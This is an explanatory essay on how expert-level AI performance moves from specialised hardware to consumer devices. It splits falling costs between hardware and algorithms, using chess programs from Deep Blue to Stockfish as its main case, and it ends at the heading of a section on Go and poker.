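# How expert-level AI performance moves from specialised hardware to consumer devices, and what makes it cheaper

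## What it means for a fixed level of skill to become cheaper

In 1997, beating the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, required IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with purpose-built chess chips. A chess program on an ordinary phone now plays better than either Deep Blue or Kasparov did. Other artificial intelligence (AI) skills have also appeared first on expensive, specialised equipment and then, at the same standard, on consumer hardware years or sometimes only months later. Researchers have tried to measure how long this takes and how much of it is due to cheaper computing rather than better methods. Their answers differ considerably, partly because they measure different things under the same name.

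### The level, the frontier and the lag

To show that a skill has become cheaper, an analyst must choose a *fixed capability level*, which is a constant score or playing strength such as 75% of the answers right on a particular exam, and track its cost from year to year. The *frontier* is the best performance of any system at a given date, regardless of cost, and it changes over time. The *diffusion lag* is the time between the first system to reach a level and the first to reach it on a named consumer device. Naming the device matters because the lag will usually be shorter for a $2,500 graphics card than for a phone.

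The choice of skill level affects how much of the progress seems to come from better algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, point out that an easy threshold makes better algorithms look unimportant, because early systems could have reached it with a little more computing. A hard threshold makes the new algorithm seem to explain everything, because the old methods might need an almost unlimited amount of computing to reach it. Erdil and Besiroglu found that one earlier estimate of the pace of progress in image recognition could vary about tenfold depending on the threshold chosen.

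### Cost as a fraction

The usual unit of computing work in AI is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as the multiplication of two decimal numbers. The number of operations that a computation uses is its *compute*. The cost of a task then follows by division:

cost = operations needed ÷ operations per dollar

The cost of performing a task at a fixed level of skill is the number of operations the task takes divided by the number of operations a dollar buys. Improvements in *algorithmic efficiency* reduce the number of operations needed. Improvements in *hardware price-performance* increase the number of operations that a dollar of hardware or rented machine time buys.

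Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the relation as a chain. An investment *i* buys a budget of *b* operations, so *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*). The budget yields a performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Together, *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). If *p* stays fixed and every dollar buys the same number of operations, solving for *i* gives back the division above. (The chain also runs forwards: improvements that let more people afford an old level let everyone reach a higher one for the same money.)

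"Algorithmic" is a loose word for the top of the fraction. The research institute Epoch AI tracks these gains on its page *AI software progress* and includes better data and training techniques among them. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) could not separate the effect of better data from that of better use of data. Anson Ho, one of that paper's first authors, wrote in a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter that "algorithmic progress" is "probably a bit of a misnomer".

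Suppose, for example, that a task costs $1,000,000. Some years later, hardware costs one eighth as much per operation, and a new algorithm needs one twentieth as many operations. The task now costs $1,000,000 ÷ (8 × 20) = $6,250, or 1/160 of the original cost.

Dollar savings are a poor measure of how much of that fall is due to hardware, because the answer depends on which improvement is counted first. If the hardware improvement is counted first, it cuts the cost from $1,000,000 to $125,000, which is 88% of the total saving. If it is counted second, the same eightfold improvement cuts the cost from $50,000 to $6,250, which is 4% of the total saving.

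Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn multiplication into addition. A factor of 8 is three doublings and a factor of 20 is about 4.3, which add up to the 7.3 doublings in a factor of 160, regardless of order. Hardware's part is log 8 ÷ log 160, about 41%, and the algorithm's is log 20 ÷ log 160, about 59%. These are the *log shares* of the two factors.

Software and hardware can contribute almost equally to a gain in speed. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper that relies on optimisation software, cites estimates for programs that find the best plan when some of the quantities must be whole numbers. The software became about 780,000 times faster on equal machines between 1991 and 2015, and the machines became about 570,000 times faster between 1993 and 2015. Multiplied together, these gains give a speedup of about 450 billion times, with software accounting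 for 51% and hardware for 49% on a log scale. These would also be their shares of a fall in cost only if a typical machine had cost the same in 1993 and 2015.

### Training and use, owning and renting

The fraction applies to two separate amounts of compute. *Training compute* is what a developer uses once to build a system, and *inference compute* is what the system uses each time it runs. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Ho and colleagues use the standard estimate that training takes about 6 operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token of training text. Producing text takes roughly 2 operations per parameter per token. By these estimates, a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens needs about 8.4 × 10²² operations to train and about 7 × 10¹² to write a 500-token answer. A person with a laptop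 needs only the inference compute, provided that somebody else has trained the model and released it.

The cost of training a model and the cost of running it can move in opposite directions. A developer can train a small model on far more text than its size seems to call for, which makes training more expensive but each later use cheaper. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer cost more to run. Pilz and colleagues analyse only training, so their figures show who can afford to build a system of a given level, but not who can afford to run one.

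Operations per dollar also depends on how much the hardware is used, not just on the chip. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million at cloud rental prices. A renter pays only for the hours of use, while an owner also pays for the hours when the hardware sits idle. Before electricity, a $2,000 graphics card that runs for one hour a day over four years costs about $1.37 per hour of use, compared with about 6 cents if it runs continuously.

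The price of renting a finished model also depends on the seller's margin and on competition. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on several tests fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, and attributes the fall to economic forces as well as to hardware and algorithms. A seller could cut its price to win customers, for example, without changing either part of the fraction.

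On a device the user owns, speed and memory set limits that prices don't reflect. A phone that performs 10¹² operations a second needs about 17 minutes for a task of 10¹⁵ operations, or 50 seconds with an algorithm that uses one twentieth as many. The electricity costs almost nothing in either case, but few people would wait 17 minutes for a chess move or a translated menu. Memory is a stricter limit, because a model too large for the phone's memory may not run at any useful speed.

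### Two meanings of "rising compute"

When people write that compute has grown, they may mean that each dollar buys more operations, which brings an existing skill to small devices. They may also mean that developers now put far more operations into their largest systems, mostly by spending more, which improves the most capable systems. The two are connected because a given budget buys more operations when each one is cheaper.

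*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, to its training compute, release period and developer. At the frontier, training compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The best model at the end of the period used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as the best model at the start.

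Mertens and colleagues then held the score fixed, at 15% after a correction for guessing, and looked for the smallest model from a major developer that reached it. The compute required fell about 50-fold. More compute can't explain this fall, and the analysis credits methods shared across the field and techniques particular to individual developers. The 80–90% figure comes from the other half of the study and doesn't explain why less compute is now needed for the same score. The 50-fold fall is measured in operations rather than dollars, so any fall in the price of an operation would reduce the cost further.

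The figure of 50 is uncertain. It rises to roughly 8,000 when the data include small developers, which suggests that a few unusually efficient models can greatly change an estimate based only on the smallest model.

Log shares can mislead in the same way. Ho and colleagues extrapolate that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, which gives compute a log share of 58% (Ho and colleagues say "slightly under two-thirds"). But the million-fold figure measures growth in the operations developers used, and most of that growth doesn't affect what a 2014 level of performance costs today. The hardware factor relevant to that cost is the change in operations per dollar. Pilz and colleagues report that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about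 every two years between 2006 and 2021, and at that pace it would improve about 23-fold in nine years. If 23 replaces the million, hardware's log share drops to about 24% and the algorithms' share rises to 76%.

This calculation is rough, because Ho and colleagues never observed a gain as large as 22,000-fold and they warn against extrapolating the trend over long periods. But even if the algorithmic gain were only 1,000-fold, the hardware share for an old skill would be about 31%, well below what the million-fold figure implies about compute at the frontier.

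### Why the order of the changes matters

Log shares do not depend on order as long as the two factors do not affect each other. The invented example assumed this, because the new algorithm needed one twentieth of the operations and each operation became 8 times cheaper whichever algorithm was running. Often that is too simple. A new method may rely on large memory, or on doing thousands of operations at once, and an old machine offers neither. Suppose the costs look like this instead:

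| | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Old hardware | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| New hardware | $125,000 | $6,250 |

Only one cell has changed. On the old hardware, the new algorithm now cuts the cost 5-fold, to $50,000, instead of 20-fold. Starting from the top left, if the hardware changes first, it cuts the cost 8-fold and the algorithm then cuts it 20-fold, so the log shares are 41% for hardware and 59% for the algorithm, as before. If the algorithm changes first, it cuts the cost only 5-fold and the hardware then cuts it 32-fold, so the shares are 68% for hardware and 32% for the algorithm. Both calculations are correct. The total of 160 is 8 × 5 × 4, and the extra factor of 4 appears only when the new hardware and the new algorithm are used together, so it counts towards whichever change comes second.

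Erdil and Besiroglu faced this problem with three factors (compute, data and algorithms), which an analyst can change in six orders. They used *Shapley values*, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over all the orders. For the table above, the average is 55% for hardware and 45% for the algorithm. This is a reasonable way to divide the joint part, but it is a convention, because no measurement could show that half of the 4 is due to the chips.

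SAT solvers are programs that check whether any choice of true and false for a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer, allowing 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The three old solvers between them solved 87 problems on the old computer and 124 on the new one. The three new solvers between them solved 124 on the old computer and 198 on the new one.

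So whichever change comes first adds 37 problems, and the other adds 74. An author could therefore attribute two-thirds of the gain to either hardware or software by adding it second. The true joint effect may be larger, since 198 is almost the maximum.

Some programs gain much more from a new machine than others. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one. MapleSat19, which won a solver competition in 2019, solved 77 on the old computer and 195 on the new one. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation for MapleSat19's poor performance on the old computer, but they suspected it was partly due to strong tuning for modern hardware.

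In machine learning, the joint contribution of hardware and algorithms may be large, because some algorithmic changes save more when a developer uses more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured algorithmic gain may therefore follow from growing compute. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) describes how faster machines also let researchers run more experiments and so find better algorithms sooner, an effect that a two-by-two table cannot show.

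In many fields, nobody has tested old software on new hardware or new software on old hardware. Analysts then estimate the contribution of either hardware or software and attribute the rest of the improvement to the other. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Katja Grace did this for chess and Go in 2013. She estimated how much playing strength a doubling of hardware adds and attributed all the remaining improvement to software. That remainder can include joint effects of hardware and software, along with any error in the hardware estimate.

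### Elo ratings

Playing strength in such studies usually means an *Elo rating*, after Arpad Elo, the physicist and chess master who devised the system. A difference between two ratings predicts the average score of one player against the other, with 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw. If player A has rating *R*ᴬ and player B has *R*ᴮ, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*ᴮ − *R*ᴬ)/400))

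If A is rated 2,700 and B 2,500, the exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, ten to that power is about 0.316, and 1 ÷ 1.316 is about 0.76. Over 100 games A should score 76 points, perhaps from 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. The table in the rating regulations of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), also gives 0.76 for differences of 198 to 206 points. FIDE uses the table, and *Some comments on the Rating system*, in an older version of its handbook, describes the formula as a close approximation. For a difference of 400 points, the formula gives 0.91 and the table 0.92.

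Only differences between chess ratings are meaningful, and only among players who are linked by games against each other or against common opponents. A rating from a computer-only list therefore can't be read directly as a rating among human grandmasters. Using "the strength of the world champion" as a fixed level across decades of chess programs requires a way to link the two lists.

Elo points add up, so a gain in points can be split between hardware and software. The resulting percentages can differ from their log shares of the fall in cost, because the points measure an increase in strength, while the fall in cost is measured at constant strength. The two sets of percentages will differ if each doubling of speed brings fewer points as programs improve.

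### Whose expertise counts

*Expert level* should mean the measured performance of skilled humans on the same task, but skilled humans vary in ability. In chess, the usual reference is one person, the world champion, and a match of a few games is a noisy measurement of who is stronger.

On written tests, the reference for expert skill is more often a panel of specialists. For GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the panel consists of people with advanced training in the subject. Their average score is lower than the best specialist's, and it depends on who took the test, how long they had and what they could look up. Such tests also include only questions whose answers someone can mark, and answering questions like these is a small part of a working chemist's job.

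Some comparisons measure AI models against other models instead of human experts. Epoch AI reports that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 can run language models that match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The target in this comparison changes each year, unlike a fixed standard such as Kasparov's strength in 1997, and last year's best model may outperform specialists on one test but do worse than them on another. Epoch AI adds that small models that anyone can download are more likely to be tuned to particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

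## Chess: from Deep Blue to a phone, and old programs on new machines

Kasparov's strength in 1997 is a convenient fixed benchmark because dated matches and ratings document chess programs' progress to that level and beyond. Three events show programs reaching it on cheaper machines.

| Date | Program and hardware | Positions searched per second | Result | Time since Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
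| May 1997 | Deep Blue, on 30 processors and 480 chess chips | 200 million | Beat Kasparov 3½–2½ | – |
| December 2006 | Deep Fritz 10, on a commercial server | 9.5 million | Beat Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, 4–2 | 9 years 7 months |
| August 2009 | Pocket Fritz 4, on an HTC Touch HD phone | about 20,000 | Scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament | 12 years 3 months |

### The supercomputer, the server and the phone

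Each of Deep Blue's chess chips searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what a chip did for one position (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*). The whole machine sustained 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in the three minutes allowed for a move.

Hsu, who designed the chips, expected a faster version to search about 30 million positions a second, which he thought might be enough to beat the champion from a desktop computer or even a laptop. Desktop machines did later beat the champion, but with ordinary processors and at lower speeds. In 2002 Deep Fritz, a program anyone could buy, drew 4–4 with Kramnik on a machine with eight Pentium III processors. According to ChessBase, it searched about three million positions a second. FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz*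 (2006) records that Deep Fritz won the return match four years later.

The 2006 machine, often called a personal computer, was a Transtec server that searched 9.46 million positions a second, according to Friedel (2022) in *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)*. ChessBase (2006) reported that the organisers kept it in a closed lift behind the stage because of its cooling fans. A good home computer could run at a little under half that speed. Coding Horror's *Chess* gives 4.45 million positions a second on the Fritz benchmark for a home-built PC with an Intel Core 2 Duo processor.

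The match is weak evidence, since Deep Fritz won only two of the six games and drew the rest. Kramnik lost one of those games by overlooking a mate in one move in a position the program had judged a forced draw. Had he drawn it, the score would have been 3½–2½. But ratings based on far more games point to the same year. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) plays programs against each other on standard machines at tournament speed, and AI Impacts, a research group, notes that the best program on the SSDF list first passed the highest human rating in 2006. That program, Rybka 1.2, was rated 2,902, while Kasparov's peak was 2,851. The list's test computer at the time had a single 1,200 MHz processor, so the lag from Deep Blue to an ordinary PC was about nine years.

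The delay was much shorter for fast games. In 1998 Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, lost 4½–1½ to a PC program in blitz and other shortened games, but beat the same program 1½–½ in slower ones. Hsu attributes this to the simple mistakes that even the best grandmasters make when they have little time. On this evidence, a PC could beat one of the best players in quick games within about a year of Deep Blue's victory, but the slower games of a championship match took most of another decade.

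Pocket Fritz 4 won the Mercosur Cup in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, running on a phone with a 528 MHz processor. *Mercosur Cup 2009*, a page from HIARCS, the maker of the program's chess engine, gives this performance a rating of 2,938 Elo and notes that this exceeds Kasparov's peak rating. The program never played a world champion. The performance rating is the average rating of its ten opponents, 2,427, plus the lead of about 511 points that the Elo formula gives for a 95% score.

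But the formula is very sensitive to small changes in such a one-sided score. One more draw in place of a win would have lowered the performance to about 2,809. Using FIDE's conversion table, which gives a smaller lead than the formula for a 95% score, would lower it by about 40 points even without that draw. SonofPearl reported in *Pocket Fritz 3 Wins 'Human' Chess Tourney* that Pocket Fritz 3 had scored 8 out of 10 in the same tournament a year earlier. That score works out at roughly 2,650. The twelve-year lag to a phone is therefore plausible, but ten games against players rated between 2,342 and 2,522 can't establish it. They do show how quickly handhelds replaced desktops at this lower level. The tournament's computer entrant in 2005 had been a 3.5 GHz desktop, according to ChessBase's *Shredder 9.0 wins the Copa Mercosur* (2005).

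The server searched one twenty-first as many positions per second as Deep Blue, and the phone searched one ten-thousandth as many. In three minutes, the phone could search 3.6 million positions and Deep Blue could search 36 billion.

Counting positions is an imperfect way to compare work, because one program may do far more on each position than another. Correcting for this changes little here, because the phone spent about 26,000 clock cycles on each position, the same order of magnitude as the 40,000 instructions Hsu counts for each of Deep Blue's. If the phone's processor carried out one instruction per cycle, Deep Blue did about 15,000 times as much work per second.

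### How programs came to search less

A chess program looks ahead through its own moves and the opponent's replies, and scores each position at the end of the search, usually in units of a pawn. It then works backwards, taking the highest score among the possible moves on its own turns and assuming the lowest on the opponent's. Claude Shannon outlined this method, called *minimax* search, in 1949.

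Looking further ahead is difficult because, by Hsu's figures, four more *plies* (a ply is a move by one player) multiply the number of positions by up to a thousand.

*Alpha-beta pruning* removes much of the work without changing the answer. Suppose the program considers a move and finds a reply that wins its queen for nothing. It doesn't need to check whether another reply is even worse, so it drops the move. With the same amount of computation, the program can search about twice as deep as plain minimax if it tries the best moves first, but it saves nothing if it tries the worst moves first.

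*Quiescence search* addresses the opposite problem, stopping too early. A program that stops just after its queen has taken a pawn will score the position as a pawn ahead, even if the opponent can take the queen next move. Quiescence search continues through the captures until the position is quiet. This makes the search two to four times as large, but in an early measurement, a program with quiescence search could match one without it that looked four plies deeper.

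Deep Blue had both techniques. Later programs improved by also pruning moves that looked unpromising but had not been refuted. In *null-move pruning*, the program tests what would happen if the side to move passed. If that side would still stand so well that the opponent would have avoided the position, the program stops searching the position. In *late-move reductions*, the program searches moves far down its list less deeply, and searches them to full depth only if the shallow search finds something good. Both techniques can miss a strong move, but the time they save usually makes up for it.

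Deep Blue's ordinary search went about 12 plies deep, with extensions to about 40 plies along forcing lines. In the position from the Kramnik match that Friedel describes, Deep Fritz reached 18 plies in 28 seconds after searching about 265 million positions, less than a hundredth of the number Deep Blue searched for a move. The comparison is somewhat favourable to Fritz, because the position was close to a forced draw and a selective search to 18 plies leaves out lines that a fuller search to 12 plies would cover.

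The *evaluation function*, which scores positions, also improved. In 1996 Kasparov was level with an earlier Deep Blue after four games, then found its weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu concluded that speed alone was not enough. For the rematch, his team put as much chess knowledge as it could on the chips and made the weight of each feature adjustable, so it could change some weights between games. Developers now make and test adjustments on a much larger scale. After changing the code, they have the new version play thousands of very fast games to see whether the change gains or loses points.

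Since 2020 a small neural network has done much of this scoring. Stockfish, a free engine that has been at or near the top for more than a decade, has used one by default since version 12. The technique is called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". A move changes only a few squares, so the program can adjust the network's earlier calculation instead of repeating all of it, which makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. Developers train the network beforehand on a very large number of scored positions.

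### A modern program on old machines

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020), Hippke, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, examined how early a home computer could have played at Kasparov's level with the right software. He slowed down Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess engine with no neural network, by limiting the number of positions it could search, and had it play some 10,000 matches against slower copies of itself and against older engines. He then matched the limits to the speeds of old processors, measured in millions of instructions per second.

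At 2020 speed the program's rating was about 3,400. At the speed of a good home computer of 1997, a 300 MHz Pentium II, it was still about 3,000. It fell to 2,850, which Hippke took as Kasparov's level, at 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz 486, which went on sale in 1994, executes about 70 million. By this estimate, a desktop computer could have matched Kasparov three years before a supercomputer beat him. Hippke calls the gap a *hardware overhang*, meaning that the machines were fast enough but nobody had yet written the program.

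The dates were uncertain by up to two years, and instructions per second are only a rough guide to how fast a machine runs a chess program. Hippke repeated the work a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021). This time he anchored the scale to a public rating list, CCRL, on which Stockfish 8 had 3,302 points when it searched about 17.5 million positions a move. He then halved the search twelve times and had each version play the one with twice its allowance. A selection of the results:

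| Positions searched per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3,302 |
| 8,738,000 | 3,288 |
| 1,092,000 | 3,205 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 |
| 68,300 | 2,802 |
| 17,100 | 2,439 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

The first halving of speed lowers the rating by 14 points and the last lowers it by 335. Extra speed therefore improves play a great deal on a very slow machine but hardly at all on a fast one. The figure that people who follow computer chess often give, 70 points per doubling of speed, holds only in the middle of the range.

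Hippke now used speeds measured by running Stockfish on the old machines: 1,000 positions a second on a 386 from 1989, 6,200 on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, and 127,000 on a 500 MHz Pentium III from 1999. With these speeds, he estimated that Stockfish could have reached Kasparov's level on a PC from about 1997, rather than 1994. The PC programs of the time reached that level only around 2006.

The date depends heavily on how long the program can search on each move, and Hippke's own numbers support a much earlier date. In his table, a rating of 2,850 requires searching roughly 80,000 positions a move. The 1995 Pentium takes 13 seconds to do this and the 1989 386 takes 80 seconds, while Kasparov and Deep Blue had about three minutes a move. Taken at face value, these figures imply that Stockfish 8 on a 386 would have been strong enough for the 1997 match. The 1997 date fits games played at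 only a few seconds a move.

The ratings at the slow end are open to doubt because they come from Stockfish playing itself, and self-play exaggerates differences. It shows a gain of 631 points between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, while the CCRL list, on which many different engines play each other, shows 379. But if self-play also exaggerates how much Stockfish loses with each halving, the slow versions are better than their ratings in the table, which strengthens the result.

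Memory is a more serious problem, because in the first experiment Hippke gave the slow versions as much as the fast ones, and old machines had little. Stockfish uses memory mainly to store positions it has already examined. Hippke found that the size of this store changes playing strength by only a few points, but he tested that on modern settings. Fitting the program into a 386 at all takes special work, and he had to recompile Stockfish 8 for the older processors and limit its memory.

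The least certain comparison is between engines and people, because the CCRL ratings come only from games between programs. Kaufman (2020) and others discussed this problem in an online thread, *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level?*. One participant guessed that Stockfish 11 on a 386 would play about evenly with grandmasters rated 2,650 to 2,700, some way below Kasparov. Another objected that engines rated 3,400 might be barely stronger against humans than engines rated 3,000. None of the participants had games that could settle the question.

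Stockfish is also tuned for current machines. Its developers test on them and have no reason to optimise its play at a few thousand positions a move. Larry Kaufman, who worked on the rival engine Komodo, found that Komodo was stronger than Stockfish when both had less than about 15 milliseconds a move. A program designed to play as well as possible on a 1994 computer would presumably beat Stockfish 8 there, so the experiment understates what modern knowledge could do on old machines.

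Engines that depend on neural networks perform less well on old machines. Hippke also tried Leela Chess Zero, which has a much larger network than NNUE and normally runs on a graphics card. It reached a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 needed only about half as much computing for the same rating. He noted that some older machines might not be able to run a large network.

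The 386 result is too fragile to rely on. The safer conclusion is that modern software could have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer by 1997, the year Deep Blue beat him, nine or ten years before PC programs actually did.

### Old programs on modern machines

The reverse experiment, running an old program on a new machine, is harder because old programs don't work with modern testing tools. Hippke first considered the 1997 version of Fritz, but it supports only its publisher's own format. He settled on Rebel 6, from a family of commercial programs that had been among the strongest since the 1980s. Rebel lost all 1,000 games in a first run against Stockfish 14. This shows that Stockfish is better but not by how much, since the Elo formula needs the weaker program to get at least an occasional draw.

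Hippke then rented a cloud server and had Rebel play 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, with one processor core and 128 MB of memory for each program. Rebel drew 18 games and lost the rest, which put it 941 rating points behind, give or take 63. Stockfish 13 was rated 3,630, which implies a rating of 2,689 for Rebel on the modern machine, up from 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium in the 1990s. Newer hardware therefore accounted for 274 of the 1,215 points between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish 13 on the server. Hippke attributed 23% of the gap to hardware and 77% to software.

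The 23% estimate could be too high or too low. The server searched 1.5 million positions a second per core, and the games allowed about 2.1 seconds a move, or some 3 million positions. Stockfish 13's rating of 3,630 is for a search of 17.5 million. If it was playing slightly below that level, Rebel's rating should be lower too, and the hardware added less than 274 points. However, Rebel's old rating came from games at tournament speed, with minutes for each move. In the new games it had a core about 200 times as fast but far less time, so it couldn't use much of the new machine's advantage. Hippke attributed the small gain to diminishing returns, but the shorter thinking time is probably part of the explanation.

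A second test covered a shorter period and avoided this problem. Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021, using a good processor costing under $1,000 from each year. The newer processor ran Stockfish about 8 times as fast. With 8 times the computing, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points, which is half of the 379-point gap on the CCRL list but only 30% of the 631-point gap from self-play. The exaggeration in self-play therefore changes the hardware share by 20 percentage points here, although it did not weaken the argument about old machines. All the games were fast, at 30 seconds or less, with typically 100 for each setting, and Hippke only assumed that longer games would give the same result.

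He put hardware's share of the gain at about half over ten years and about 22% over 25 years. He argued that no single percentage is right, because each further doubling of speed adds fewer points and software's share grows with the length of the period.

Those percentages divide the gain in points. Dividing the fall in cost requires knowing how much computing each program needs to play equally well, which Hippke also measured. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much as Stockfish 13, a difference of five doublings. Hardware improved 8-fold in the same period, which is three doublings, so it accounts for three of the eight in total, or 38%. Rebel needed to search 16 million positions a move to match Stockfish 13 searching 20,000, a factor of 800. With a core 200 times as fast, hardware's share of the doublings is 44%, nearly double the 23% that Hippke got from points.

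Even the 44% hardware share leaves out most of the gain in speed, because it is based on the 200-fold speedup of a single core, which is all Rebel can use. A complete desktop processor of 2021 ran Stockfish 8 about 11,500 times as fast as the 1995 Pentium, which raises the hardware share to 58%. However, a program benefits from the extra cores only if it can divide its search among them, which itself required advances in software.

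### Christiano's comparison

Hippke ran these tests because Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had offered a prize for them. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021), he suspected that people were lumping together software ideas that make a program stronger on any machine and ideas that only help it use a bigger machine, which would have been little use to a programmer in 1995.

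He proposed two matches to tell them apart. In one, the old program plays on the computer it was written for, and the tester finds how little computing the new program needs to beat it. Any saving must come from ideas that work at the old scale. In the other, the new program plays on its modern computer, and the tester finds how much more computing the old program needs to match it. That increase also reflects the new program's adaptation to bigger machines, so it should be larger than the saving in the first match.

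Christiano later used Hippke's graphs to compare an old engine, Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with a new one, Stockfish 8. He estimated that a team with modern algorithms could have won that championship with about one fiftieth of the computing the winner used, and that a team with modern hardware and the old algorithms could have won it for far less than a thousandth of what the winner spent on computing. Hardware therefore contributed more than algorithms, measured at the 1995 level of play. If hardware's factor were exactly 1,000, it would account for 64% of the combined gain on a log scale, and its actual share is higher because the factor is larger than that.

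At a modern level of play, the answer is reversed. No realistic amount of hardware would bring the 1995 program up to the standard of 2015, because extra computing would stop improving its play before it reached that level. Erdil and Besiroglu's point about easy and hard thresholds therefore holds in chess too. The 1995 measurement is the relevant one for the spread of a skill to cheap devices, because the skill being spread is the old one.

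Put side by side, the estimates look like this:

| Programs compared | Measure | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 and 13 | Elo points, CCRL list | 50% | 50% |
| Stockfish 3 and 13 | Elo points, self-play | 30% | 70% |
| Stockfish 3 and 13 | Log share of computing cost | 38% | 62% |
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | Elo points | 23% | 77% |
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | Log share, one core | 44% | 56% |
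| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | Log share, whole processor | 58% | 42% |
| Fritz (1995) and Stockfish 8 | Log share at the 1995 level | over 64% | under 36% |

Of the splits in the table, Hippke published only those in the Elo rows for Rebel and the CCRL list and in the self-play row. The log shares are calculated from his and Christiano's factors.

Christiano chose Stockfish 8 because versions from 12 onwards include a trained network, and training it took more computing than anyone had in 1995. Running such a version on an old machine counts gains from modern hardware as software progress. He wanted to exclude anything learned with more computing than a team had at the time, or at least to measure how much it contributed. Hippke's tests with Stockfish 13 do neither, so some of the 800-fold saving over Rebel comes from training compute.

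Stockfish 8 also has this problem to some extent, because its developers tuned it with huge numbers of test games on modern computers. Opening books and endgame tables raise the same problem, but they matter less. The complete tables for positions with up to seven pieces fill about 140 terabytes and add around 50 points. Hippke ran his tests without them.

Christiano also remarked that the saving would be far larger if the comparison were with Deep Blue instead of Fritz. The 2009 phone's search, ten thousand times smaller than Deep Blue's, already suggests this. But part of that larger saving arises because Deep Blue was designed to win one match as soon as possible, at any price, while Fritz had to be economical from the start and ran on the sort of computer that people could buy.

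### The long trend, and phones today

The SSDF list starts in 1984, when the best program, on a 4 MHz processor, had a rating of 1,631. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the list up to 2018 and found that the best rating rose almost linearly. In July 2019 Stockfish 9 was second on the list with 3,493, so the best rating rose by an average of more than 50 points a year over 35 years.

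Elo ratings can rise at a steady rate even when the improvements behind them are uneven. The SSDF moved to faster test computers only occasionally, and each move gives a rough estimate of how much hardware added to ratings. In 2008 it replaced a 1,200 MHz machine with a four-core one at 2.4 GHz, and the average program gained about 120 points. The best rating rose by as much as the trend would have added in four years, partly because a new version of Rybka appeared at the same time.

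By 2019 the next change of machine brought much smaller gains. SSDF (2019) lists several engines on both the four-core computer and its 3.6 GHz successor. Stockfish 8 rose from 3,413 points on the old machine to 3,432 on the new one, while Stockfish 9 gained 48 points and Komodo 12.3 gained 11. Most of these ratings have margins of error of 25 to 40 points, so the newer machine may have made no difference to some engines. Hippke's flattening curve thus also appears in games that other people played, at tournament speed and against many opponents. Draws may explain part of the flattening, since two nearly perfect players will draw most of their games however fast their computers are.

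It is not known whether the gains from larger machines level off even sooner for programs with NNUE. Commenters quoted in Chess for All Ages (2021) suspected that these engines gain little or nothing from larger machines, but the thread had begun with a complaint that the rating list's test procedure was at fault.

Because of this flattening, a phone loses little playing strength by being slower than a desktop. A phone searching only 20,000 positions a second, as the one in Buenos Aires did, would search 3.6 million in three minutes. Hippke's table gives Stockfish 8 a rating of about 3,260 for a search of that size. That is about 400 rating points above Kasparov's peak, and at that gap he could expect to score about 9 points in 100 games.

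Phones have become many times faster since 2009, and the engines have improved too. With the same amount of search, Stockfish 8 was rated 3,302 and Stockfish 13 was rated 3,630. A current phone running a current engine therefore probably plays at between 3,300 and 3,600 on the rating scale used for engines. We can only guess how it would do against a human, because no world champion has played a major match against a computer since Kramnik in 2006.

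## Go and poker: expensive preparation, cheap play

Deep Blue did nearly all its computing during the game, whereas the best Go and poker programs do most of theirs beforehand. They store the result, a trained neural network or a table of strategy, in a file that anyone can copy. The costs of preparation and play fell at different rates.

### How Go programs moved work out of the game

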